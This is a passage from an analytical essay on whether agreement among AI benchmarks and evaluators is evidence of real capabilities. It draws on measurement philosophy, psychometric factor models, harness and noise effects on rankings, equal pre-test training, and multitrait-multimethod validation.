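Jonah Schupbach proposed a more practical test in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). A new method adds support if the hypothesis leads you to expect the same result again, and a rival explanation that earlier results haven't ruled out leads you to expect a different one. Gouy's observations in a country cellar were valuable because they would have shown less movement if street vibrations had been shaking the grains.

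Suppose an AI system gets a high score on a published set of programming tasks. It might have the skill, it might have memorized the published answers, or the scoring program might be accepting bad solutions. Say these explanations have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose also that another good result has a 90% chance if the true explanation predicts one, and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

| Evidence | Skill | Memorized answers | Lax scoring |
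|---|---|---|---|
| High score on the first published set | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| High score on a second published set, same scoring | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| High score on newly written tasks, same scoring | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| Experts also approve the solutions to the new tasks | 90% | 6% | 4% |

A high score on the second published set doesn't help distinguish the three explanations, because all three predict it. A high score on the new tasks nearly rules out memorization but not lax scoring, which expert review then addresses. The new tasks are a better test than the second published set even if they look much more like the original tasks, with the same programming language and the same kind of bug.

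Schupbach's account turns a vague question about independence into a list of rival explanations that people can argue over, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. A table like the one above can't rule out a rival that nobody has thought of. Castellani reports a related demand from Richard Dawid, who thinks Perrin's agreement is convincing only if nobody has another explanation and there is reason to doubt that an undiscovered one exists.

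### Whether two procedures measure the same quantity

So far we have assumed that the methods measure the same thing, even if imperfectly. Eran Tal, a philosopher who studies how laboratories measure time, argues that nobody can determine whether they do before working out how to correct their results.

A caesium clock in Boulder, Colorado, about 1,650 metres above sea level, gains roughly 16 nanoseconds a day on an identical clock at the coast because, under general relativity, clocks run faster at higher altitudes. Once laboratories correct for altitude and other known effects, the clocks agree. In Tal's view, two procedures measure the same quantity if their results, corrected using well-supported models of both procedures, agree within their stated uncertainties. If the results still differ, a correction may be missing or the procedures may be measuring different quantities, and the readings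 alone can't show which.

METR's time horizons pose the same problem. METR's researchers attribute much of the gap between their tasks and SWE-bench Verified to poor estimates of how long people need to fix the easier bugs. If they are right, better estimates should bring the results closer, and the two suites may be measuring the same horizon. A correction chosen because it closes the gap would not show this, but timing programmers who are new to the code on those same bugs would test the explanation.

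The physicist Percy Bridgman held in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept is nothing more than the operations people use to apply it. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are two concepts, and physicists use one word for them because the results match wherever both methods can be used. Two AI test suites would likewise define two abilities, and even a close match between their results would show only that those abilities are correlated.

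Bridgman's view gives a good reason not to assume that agreement extends beyond the cases tested. Nobody can lay a ruler between two stars, so the agreement of rulers and light on Earth doesn't show that they would agree out there. Two suites that agree on one-hour tasks may disagree on tasks that take a week. But his view makes it hard to explain why one procedure should count as a correction of another. When physicists compare two clocks, they allow for altitude because a theory that covers both clocks predicts its effect. They would have nothing to correct if each clock simply defined its own kind of time.

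### Conditions that survive the objections

Agreement still counts as evidence after these arguments, but only under conditions that someone other than the researchers can check.

1. The researchers can say what would have counted as disagreement. Horizons of 40 and 60 minutes agree if each could be wrong by a factor of two. With errors that large, 25 and 90 minutes would have agreed as well, so the match is worth little.

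2. For each added method, they can name a rival explanation that was still open and that would probably have produced a different result. If they can't name one, the method is a repetition.

3. They have not adjusted one method to reproduce the results of another. Where they have, the two count as one method for any result that the adjustment affects.

4. They chose their corrections on evidence other than the agreement, and the same corrections work on cases that played no part in choosing them.

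5. They report the methods that disagreed, as Victor Henri's film of latex grains did with Perrin's results. If they set a method aside, they give a reason other than its result.

6. They claim only what the agreement needs, over the range where they compared the methods. Perrin's results supported particles that people can count, but not the hard spheres in his equations. Two suites that put the same AI systems in the same order likewise support that order only for tasks like the ones tested.

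## Three views of why AI evaluations agree

AI systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Some researchers think this is because the systems differ in a general capability. Others point to a different common factor, such as the size of the systems or the format of the questions. Still others think AI systems have several capabilities and that a single number hides them. These explanations can be combined, and most of the researchers discussed below accept parts of more than one.

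### A general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls a world "deep" if a single ability lies behind all the tests. Developers in such a world can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve across the board because customers want them to and developers pay for it. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while language models trained only to predict web text overtook specialized programs at many language tasks.

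Epoch built its index to capture a single capability factor, and the index predicts most benchmark scores well. This doesn't show that the world is deep, because benchmark scores would look much the same in a contingent world. The essay leans slightly towards the contingent view.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found the same pattern in language models, along with a strong general factor. They suggest that the models may share "a common underlying efficiency in processing information and solving problems".

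They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. A student who has studied every subject will do well in all the exams without necessarily being quick to learn a new subject. For that reason, and because their tests covered a narrow range, they call the factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence".

Similar growth rates offer another kind of support. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that its doubling time for hacking tasks is close to the one in METR's data on software tasks. A single growing capability would explain the match, but AISI doesn't claim that there is one. It describes software engineering as a related but broader set of skills, so overlap between the two fields could also explain the match.

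### Something else the tests share

Factor analysis comes from the study of people. Language models vary in size far more than people do, and one model can be a hundred times larger than another. Their size is usually given as the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and larger models tend to do better on almost every test.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size. In his statistical model, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. When he fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared. He still believes that capabilities exist, and he designed the statistical model to find the ones that size had obscured.

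His argument is a stronger objection to the idea of a single capability than to the scores. If larger models do reason better, size explains the improvement but doesn't make the reasoning less useful. Size also leaves a lot unexplained. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and their general factor, so parameter count accounts for less than a third of the variation in that factor. However, parameter count is a rough measure of scale because it leaves out how much text a model was trained on.

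Release date raises a similar problem. In a school with pupils aged six to sixteen, children with bigger feet spell better. The correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age, because foot size and spelling don't depend on a shared skill, even though older children really do spell better.

The size of such an effect is easy to calculate. Suppose two suites correlate at r, and their correlations with release date are a and b. If the relationships are linear, the correlation that remains after allowing for date is

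(r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

With r at 0.75 and both a and b at 0.8, this comes to 0.11/0.36, or about 0.31, so most of the agreement disappears after allowing for date. The drop is consistent with two views. Someone who believes in a general capability can argue that later systems have more of it, so allowing for date removes what the tests measure. A sceptic can argue that developers improved many separate skills over the same years.

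Test format is more worrying, because it can raise scores without any gain in useful skill. Psychologists use the term method effect for correlation that comes from a shared format or scoring rule. Of the twelve tests Ilić and Gignac used, nine came from a single collection, MMLU, and eleven were multiple-choice. A model good at eliminating wrong options could score higher on all eleven.

Training aimed at tests could have the same result. A developer who prepares a model for every popular benchmark will raise all the scores together, whether the model memorized answers or practised similar questions. Some of this training may be useful to customers. In the contingent world, models improve through such training, and Epoch's essay mentions heavy spending on specialized training data as possible evidence for that world. The scores would then be accurate for the tasks developers worked on but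 would overstate ability on other tasks.

### Several capabilities

People who believe in several capabilities can accept that test scores correlate. They object to treating the shared part as the whole story.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 language models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they gave names such as "long-document comprehension" and "graduate-level reasoning". Two of the models had nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but quite different strengths on the eight factors. GPQA and TriviaQA share a question-and-answer format, but GPQA fell under graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA under long-document comprehension.

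Finding eight factors conflicts less with finding one general factor than it seems to. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their eight skills were uncorrelated, and that assumption can spread a general factor across several narrower ones. They also say that eight is not the only correct number.

Epoch's data show a difference of this kind between developers. The "Claudiness" essay describes a second, much weaker pattern that remains after allowing for general capability. Some models were good at multi-step computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five that best fitted this pattern were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the advantage in software persists in recent models, while the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. This difference matters to someone choosing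 a model to write software, and a single score wouldn't show it.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) starts instead with the tasks. The researchers wrote rubrics for the demands that a question can make, such as verbal comprehension, attention or specialist knowledge. The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to give each question a level on every scale. The researchers then profiled each system's abilities by measuring how its success rate fell as each demand rose. They also trained separate programs to predict from these levels whether a system would answer a new question correctly. One scale rates how hard the answer is to guess, so that an easy multiple-choice format is less likely to be mistaken for ability.

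Factor studies have to compare many systems, and including many weak models can change the resulting factors. A demand profile needs results from only one system, but the researchers chose its scales in advance, partly from theories of human psychology. Giving two scales different names doesn't prove that they measure separate abilities. If new systems always improved on every scale together, a general capability might still be the reason.

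Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, asks what justifies calling a score "reasoning". He takes his answer from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who held in 1955 that such a term gets its meaning from a network of testable relations, which they called a nomological network.

Before writing a reasoning benchmark, researchers would define what reasoning includes, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or solving a syllogism. They would also predict how it relates to other capabilities. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. The researchers would then test many models and check whether the scores match these predictions. Two tests of reasoning should correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less with tests of other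 capabilities (discriminant validity). Low correlations are harder to find in AI because scores on almost all tests correlate.

When a prediction fails, the benchmark or the network could be wrong. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmark would never discover that a network borrowed from human psychology doesn't fit AI.

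The psychologist Denny Borsboom sets a higher standard. He thinks a test is valid only if the capability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, and that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that researchers have so far traced mostly narrow behaviours, such as addition, to mechanisms inside language models. He adds that if a capability causes the scores, the predicted correlations should appear, so checking for them is worthwhile either way. He doesn't rule out a general factor, and the theory of human capabilities he uses as an example places one above reasoning and the other capabilities.

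### General factors without a general cause

Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether a general factor needs a single cause. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that people's test scores correlate because of a general ability, which he later described as mental energy. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, replied that Spearman's evidence was "by no means 'crucial'", because it was equally consistent with there being no general ability. He used dice to generate scores that contained no general factor, and they still showed Spearman's pattern of correlations.

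Thomson developed this into the sampling model. Imagine that language models have 100 small skills, such as matching brackets or ignoring an irrelevant sentence. All the skills vary equally from model to model, and being good at one has no connection with being good at another. Each test draws on a random selection of the skills, and the score is their sum. Two tests that use n₁ and n₂ skills will on average share n₁ × n₂/100 of them, and their correlation is

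(number of shared skills) / √(n₁ × n₂)

If a coding test uses 81 skills and a law test uses 64, they share about 52 and correlate at 51.84/72, or 0.72. Adding a chemistry test and a spelling test gives this table:

| Test | Skills used | Correlation with coding | With law | With chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 81 | | | |
| Law | 64 | 0.72 | | |
| Chemistry | 49 | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| Spelling | 36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

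A single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reproduces all six correlations exactly. The factor corresponds to a model's total across the 100 skills, but that total doesn't cause anything. When a developer improves one skill, the total rises, but only the tests that use that skill improve.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck had three objections to the model. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although the model predicts low ones. Repeating digits forwards looks like nearly the same task as repeating them backwards, but scores on the two correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although the model predicts wider harm. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that the facts behind these objections are well established.

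Skills might also start out separate and help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow harder arguments, and following arguments teaches new words. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, call this mutualism and borrow their equation from the study of ecosystems. If xᵢ is a person's level on skill i, then

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ

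Here aᵢ is the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the limit the skill would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much skill j helps skill i. The sum runs over all the other skills. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

They simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills each. The limits averaged 3 and were unrelated to each other, and every M was 0.05. With help from the other 15 skills, the average skill settles at 12, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. The skills were correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. In another simulation, the skills didn't help each other, but their limits were correlated, as they would be if they had a common cause. The skills were again correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them too.

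In the simplest case, where all the skills help each other equally, mutualism and a one-factor model imply the same correlations. No analysis of the final scores could then tell them apart, but tracking the skills as they develop might. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a general factor did.

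AI researchers could run a more direct test by training a model further on one skill and then measuring the others. Mutualism predicts that the gains will spread as training continues, even to untrained skills. The sampling model predicts gains only on tests that use the trained skill. If there is a single general ability, all skills should improve if the training raises that ability, but otherwise only the trained skill should.

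### Telling the views apart

Epoch's essay suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which models can't have seen in training, and checking whether it tracks the general dimension. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which could bias which benchmark gets chosen.

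The views also differ in what they predict for other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | General capability | Something else the tests share | Several capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | Unusual new tests give much the same order, even among systems of similar size and date | Agreement falls sharply among systems of similar size and date, or between tests with different formats | The order is stable within a field and changes between fields |
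| Factor structure | One large factor appears in unrelated collections and remains after allowing for scale and format | The large factor shrinks after allowing for scale, date or format | The same few narrower factors appear in unrelated collections |
| Time horizons | Doubling times are similar across unrelated fields | Doubling times match where suites share methods or developers train for both, and differ elsewhere | Each field has its own horizon and its own rate of growth |
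| Results at work | A general score predicts performance even in jobs unlike the tests | If scale is the cause, work improves along with scores; if format or test training is the cause, scores improve more than work | A profile matched to the job predicts performance better than a general score |

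## Do different benchmarks and evaluators rank AI systems alike?

Two evaluators should agree most easily when they run the same benchmark on the same system, because the tasks and the scoring rule are identical. Only the harness and chance can then cause differences, but together they can still produce very different scores.

### One benchmark in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with a typical human. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

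The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and in it a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense the history when it gets long. The benchmark's organisers ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each:

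| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing Astra's reasoning effort moves its score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in OpenAI's adapter. The technology site The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning in OpenAI's adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

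OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but the independent runs with Astra also showed a gain.

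These results are weak evidence about whether changing the harness would reorder the models. Astra scores well above Sol in both kinds of harness, but the scores come from different sets of games. The clearest mistakes come from comparing scores across harnesses. TNW traced a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, and admitted publishing it too. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

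According to ARC Prize, one harness measures how models compare through a minimal interface, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Both are reasonable things to measure, but neither harness is neutral. A common interface disadvantages a model trained to rely on retained reasoning more than one that happens to write good notes. If every developer supplies its own memory features, the test compares their software as well as their models. Two models from different companies could therefore rank in opposite orders on the two harnesses even if neither evaluator made a mistake.

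### The same test three times

Even with a fixed harness, a second run can give a different score, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in English and in Spanish, with and without a request to reason step by step. They ran each of the four conditions three times. Ten of the 12 resulting rankings ordered at least one pair of models differently from the majority result of the three runs in that condition.

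The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because eight models make 28 pairs and a single swapped pair is enough to count against a ranking. If every pair had an independent 6% chance of swapping, about 82% of rankings would contain a swap, even though an average of 94% of the pairs in each ranking would be in the right order. The swaps also did not affect the large differences between models, and using three runs instead of one did not change which gaps were statistically significant.

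Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues recommend at least two runs, because two removed about 83% of the swaps. Some of that improvement comes from the comparison itself, since the majority result used as the reference includes those same runs. Rerunning the same problems also can't show how much scores depend on which problems were chosen. At a success rate near 80%, a new set of 105 equally hard problems would typically move a model's score by about 4 points, more than the 2.2 points separating the two leaders, Grok-4 and o3-mini.

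### Different benchmarks on the same subject

Most studies that compare benchmarks use Kendall's τ instead of Spearman's ρ. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems that two tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The five invented systems in the first section make ten pairs, and suites X and Y order eight of them the same way, so τ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Spearman's ρ for the same two rankings was 0.8, so a τ of 0.6 from one study and a ρ of 0.8 from another may describe equally good agreement.

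Two benchmarks meant to test the same skill can agree only weakly on how models rank. *CTI-Bench* and *AthenaBench* both test whether models can rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify the attackers behind an incident. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, compared their rankings of the same ten models and found a rank correlation (τ) of only 0.29 for the first task and 0.24 for the second. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the severity tests put roughly 29 pairs in the same order and 16 in opposite orders. Some models' ranks differed by five places between the two benchmarks.

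The two benchmarks differ in how they extract an answer from a model's text, how they treat an attacker with several names, and how they score. These differences coincide with the disagreement, but the audit doesn't prove that they cause it. The audit also found that a single component accounts for 95% of the variation in scores. Both findings can be true because one component can capture the large gaps between strong and weak models while small scoring details determine the order of models with similar scores.

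Benchmark designers often defend a new benchmark by showing that it correlates with an established one. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) showed how much freedom this leaves designers, using results from more than 50 benchmarks and over 200 models, up to January 2024. The models are now old, but the statistical problems remain.

How well a benchmark appears to agree with others depends on which one it is compared with. The second version of Alpaca, a test of how well models follow instructions, had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.57 with a conversation test called MT-Bench and 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. Both comparison tests supposedly measure similar abilities, so a designer could have reported either number. Researchers have also used different cut-offs for "high" agreement, and some applied the same cut-off to rank correlations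 and to correlations between raw scores, which tend to be about 0.2 higher.

The choice of models affected agreement even more. When Perlitz and colleagues compared models ranked next to each other, benchmarks agreed less than they did on models picked at random, and the gap grew as the groups got smaller. Different benchmarks almost never had the same top three models in the same order.

The researchers recommend comparing a new benchmark with the average of several others, using at least ten randomly chosen models, and judging the result against how well other benchmarks do in the same comparison. These rules cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. They make studies of agreement more consistent with each other, but they don't make the benchmarks agree any better. Choosing models at random from the full range also tends to make agreement look higher, so the researchers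 want separate figures for groups of models that perform similarly.

### Why close rivals change places

Suppose each system has a true ability, and its score on a test is that ability plus an error. Let s be the standard deviation of true ability among the systems, and e the standard deviation of the error. Two tests have errors of the same size that are unrelated to each other. The scores on each test then have a variance of s² + e², and the part that the two tests share has a variance of s². The expected correlation is

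s² / (s² + e²)

The table keeps e at 3 points and changes only the systems. The last column assumes that abilities and errors follow a normal distribution.

| Spread of true ability (s) | Expected correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.92 | 87% |
| 5 points | 0.74 | 76% |
| 3 points | 0.50 | 67% |
| 2 points | 0.31 | 60% |

The tests are equally accurate in every row of the table. Two benchmarks can therefore agree very well across all models but agree only slightly more often than chance on how the best ones rank. A company choosing among the three leading systems is in the situation shown near the bottom of the table, while the correlation it reads about may come from the rows at the top.

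The error in this formula is everything the two tests don't share. Part of it is noise, which shrinks as the tests get longer. The rest is a system's real strength or weakness on one test's material, which longer tests don't remove. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for methods that analyse tables of data, contains a proof that the expected τ between two independent benchmarks approaches 1 as both grow. That can hold only if both benchmarks draw on the same kind of data. If two very long tests still disagree about closely matched systems, they are probably measuring partly different things.

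Evaluators can estimate how much of the disagreement between two benchmarks is noise by checking each benchmark against itself. Suppose the two benchmarks correlate at 0.31 among closely ranked systems. If two equally long versions of the same benchmark also correlate at only 0.31, noise explains all the disagreement. If the two versions correlate at 0.80, and the same is true of the other benchmark, noise explains little. Dividing 0.31 by 0.80 gives an estimate of 0.39 for the correlation between the underlying abilities. Perlitz and colleagues took the benchmark scores as given but say future studies should include such checks.

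### Giving every model the same preparation

Rankings may keep differing partly because developers prepare their models for different tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that one family of models can look better than another just because its training included more material like the test. They proposed training all the models on the same relevant data before comparing them.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They first tested every model as it was. Then they trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on held-out questions from the same benchmark.

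| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variation in scores due to the first component | 70% | 86% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 24% of pairs of models in opposite orders, and a τ of 0.76 means 12%, so equal preparation removed about half the disagreement. Agreement with other benchmarks rose more for NQ-Open than for most. It was one of two benchmarks in the study that required models to write an answer instead of rating possible answers, so unfamiliarity with the format may have lowered some models' scores.

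To test whether the extra training created the agreement instead of revealing it, the researchers ranked the models before that training by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. For base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, this ranking had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after the extra training, so the order was largely present beforehand. The check worked less well for instruction-tuned models, with a τ of 0.51. The researchers had expected this because instruction tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

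The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. By the formula above, such a wide range makes agreement easier, but it can't explain the increase in agreement, because the models were the same before and after training. The choice of benchmarks may have made the increase slightly larger. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training, and equal preparation would probably have raised agreement least on these. They also left out a benchmark that had ranked models in roughly the reverse order of nearly all the others, which they attributed to the wording of its prompts. Including it would have lowered the agreement before training, so leaving it out didn't exaggerate the gain by lowering the starting level.

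Training also changes what the ranking measures, from how good a model is at a task to how good it can become, which the researchers call its potential. The ranking after training suits a company that plans to adapt a model to its own work, but someone who will use the model unchanged still needs the first ranking, with its disagreements.

Nobody knows whether unequal preparation explains why benchmarks rank the best commercial models differently, because some developers make it hard for outsiders to train these models. Many newer benchmarks also lack training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that needs no training set. The method brought the rankings on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA much closer together. It also left the rankings on GSM8K and a close variant as consistent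 with each other as before, as a sound method should.

### Fixed tests and popular votes

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks models by users' votes on answers to questions the users write themselves, with no answer key. A model can gain points on a multiple-choice test by guessing, or gain votes by sounding friendly, but neither method works on both. Agreement between Arena rankings and multiple-choice scores would therefore be better evidence that a capability is real than agreement between two multiple-choice tests.

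In data from early 2024, agreement with the Arena varied widely between benchmarks. Perlitz and colleagues found that the Arena had a τ of 0.87 with MT-Bench and 0.82 with Alpaca, which both use a language model to judge open-ended answers. The τ was 0.76 with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, but only 0.36 with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines MMLU with other fixed tests. Each figure comes from 20 randomly chosen models, so differences between samples may account for part of that gap.

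*LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, showed broadly the same trend as the Arena, but some models did noticeably better on one than on the other. The paper treats this as a reason to prefer checkable answers, since style can sway a judge. That concern is fair, but style doesn't explain every difference. Voters may also reward clear writing or helpful detail, which many users want but an answer key ignores.

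The more recent *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes in a company. It ranked 12 models on the benchmark and again on predictions about real changes, and the two rankings correlated at ρ = 0.92. The benchmark picked the better forecaster of real changes in 89% of pairs of models, more often than LMArena's ranking did. However, the comparison with LMArena was not in the original plan, which required a leaderboard that listed all 12 models, and LMArena lacked one of them.

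The main result is also less certain than a ρ of 0.92 suggests. The 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two changes at US banks lowers ρ to 0.73. The same five models led both rankings, and the same three came last. In the middle, five models had nearly equal scores on the real changes, and one of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell from second place to fifth. The formula predicts this pattern when most of the agreement comes from large gaps and the models in between have similar scores.

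### What the rankings favour

The rankings are evidence against a strong version of the view that AI systems have several separate capabilities. If the order of the systems depended mainly on the field, benchmarks in the same field should agree much better than benchmarks in different fields. Epoch AI found a real but small difference, with a median ρ of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. Before Zhang and colleagues gave the systems extra training, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed less with each other (0.55) than with tests of common sense (0.64).

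A weaker version of that view is still plausible. After the extra training, the two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of 0.84 with each other and between 0.66 and 0.77 with benchmarks in other fields. Equal preparation may therefore have revealed a separate mathematical ability that unequal preparation had hidden, although one pair of benchmarks is weak evidence for it.

The same experiment is relevant to the worry that training aimed at tests raises all of a model's scores together. The rankings of these 61 models agreed more once every model had the same amount of preparation, so uneven preparation seems to have made them agree less. The experiment doesn't rule out more even preparation among newer commercial models.

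Rankings don't yet show whether AI systems have one general capability or many separate skills that improve together with scale. After equal preparation, the first component of the scores rose with the computing power used to train the models. As with release date, this fits either explanation. Low agreement among systems with similar scores also fits both, because noise alone would produce it.

A better test would compare models of similar scale and release date on long, unrelated benchmarks, and would also measure how consistently each benchmark ranks them. If the benchmarks still agreed about as well as their noise allows, something other than scale or date would have to explain the shared ranking. If each benchmark ranked the models consistently but the rankings didn't match, the agreement over the full range of models would mostly reflect the growth of AI systems over time.

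## Do benchmarks agree because they share a concept or a format?

Two reasoning benchmarks may rank models alike because both test reasoning or because both are multiple-choice tests. To separate these explanations, researchers also need a reasoning benchmark in another format and a multiple-choice benchmark on something other than reasoning.

Psychologists had the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a trait combined with a method. The trait is what the tester wants to measure, and the method is every part of the procedure that could also be used to measure something else. They proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

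### Two traits and two methods

Suppose researchers test a group of models on reasoning and on knowledge, each once with multiple-choice questions and once with essays that experts mark. That makes four tests and six pairs of tests. The table gives invented correlations for two such sets of tests.

| Pair of tests | Collection 1 | Collection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different format | 0.60 | 0.60 |
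| Different trait, same format | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Different trait, different format | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Campbell and Fiske's first requirement is convergent validity: tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. Both collections meet this requirement, each with a correlation of 0.60 (top row).

The other two rows concern discriminant validity. The top value should be higher than the bottom one, because the tests in the bottom row share neither trait nor format, and ideally higher than the middle one too. Collection 1 passes both comparisons easily. Collection 2 barely passes the first and fails the second, since the results of its multiple-choice reasoning test agree more closely with those of a multiple-choice knowledge test than with those of a reasoning essay. With three or more traits, Campbell and Fiske also check that the traits relate to each other in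 the same way across methods.

Suppose a score is the sum of unrelated parts: one that all four tests share, one for the trait, one for the format, and a remainder. The bottom row then measures only the shared part, and each of the other rows adds one more part, whose size we can find by subtracting the bottom row. In Collection 1, the trait adds 0.40 and the format 0.10. In Collection 2, the trait adds only 0.05 and the format 0.25. A paper that reported only the 0.60 would look equally convincing in both cases.

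Most of the real data Campbell and Fiske found looked more like Collection 2. In one study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel. Two measures of hunger, one from the wheel and one from an obstruction box, correlated at only 0.48.

Another of their examples uses verbal and pictorial questions to test knowledge of mechanical facts and of electrical facts. Tests of the same subject in different formats correlated at 0.61 and 0.51. Tests of different subjects in the same format correlated at 0.63 and 0.64, and tests that shared neither subject nor format correlated at 0.49 and 0.45. Averaging and subtracting as before gives about 0.47 for the general part, 0.17 for format and 0.09 for subject. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that the general part made up 61% of the systematic variation in scores.

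That 61% could reflect technical ability, but Campbell and Fiske pointed out that it could equally come from other things all four tests had in common, such as multiple-choice questions, machine-readable answer sheets, or differences in how hard people tried. They wrote that the general part "remains uninterpretable" until someone adds methods and traits that differ more.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and their labels

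In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. The models came from 31 families, and the open ones ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters.

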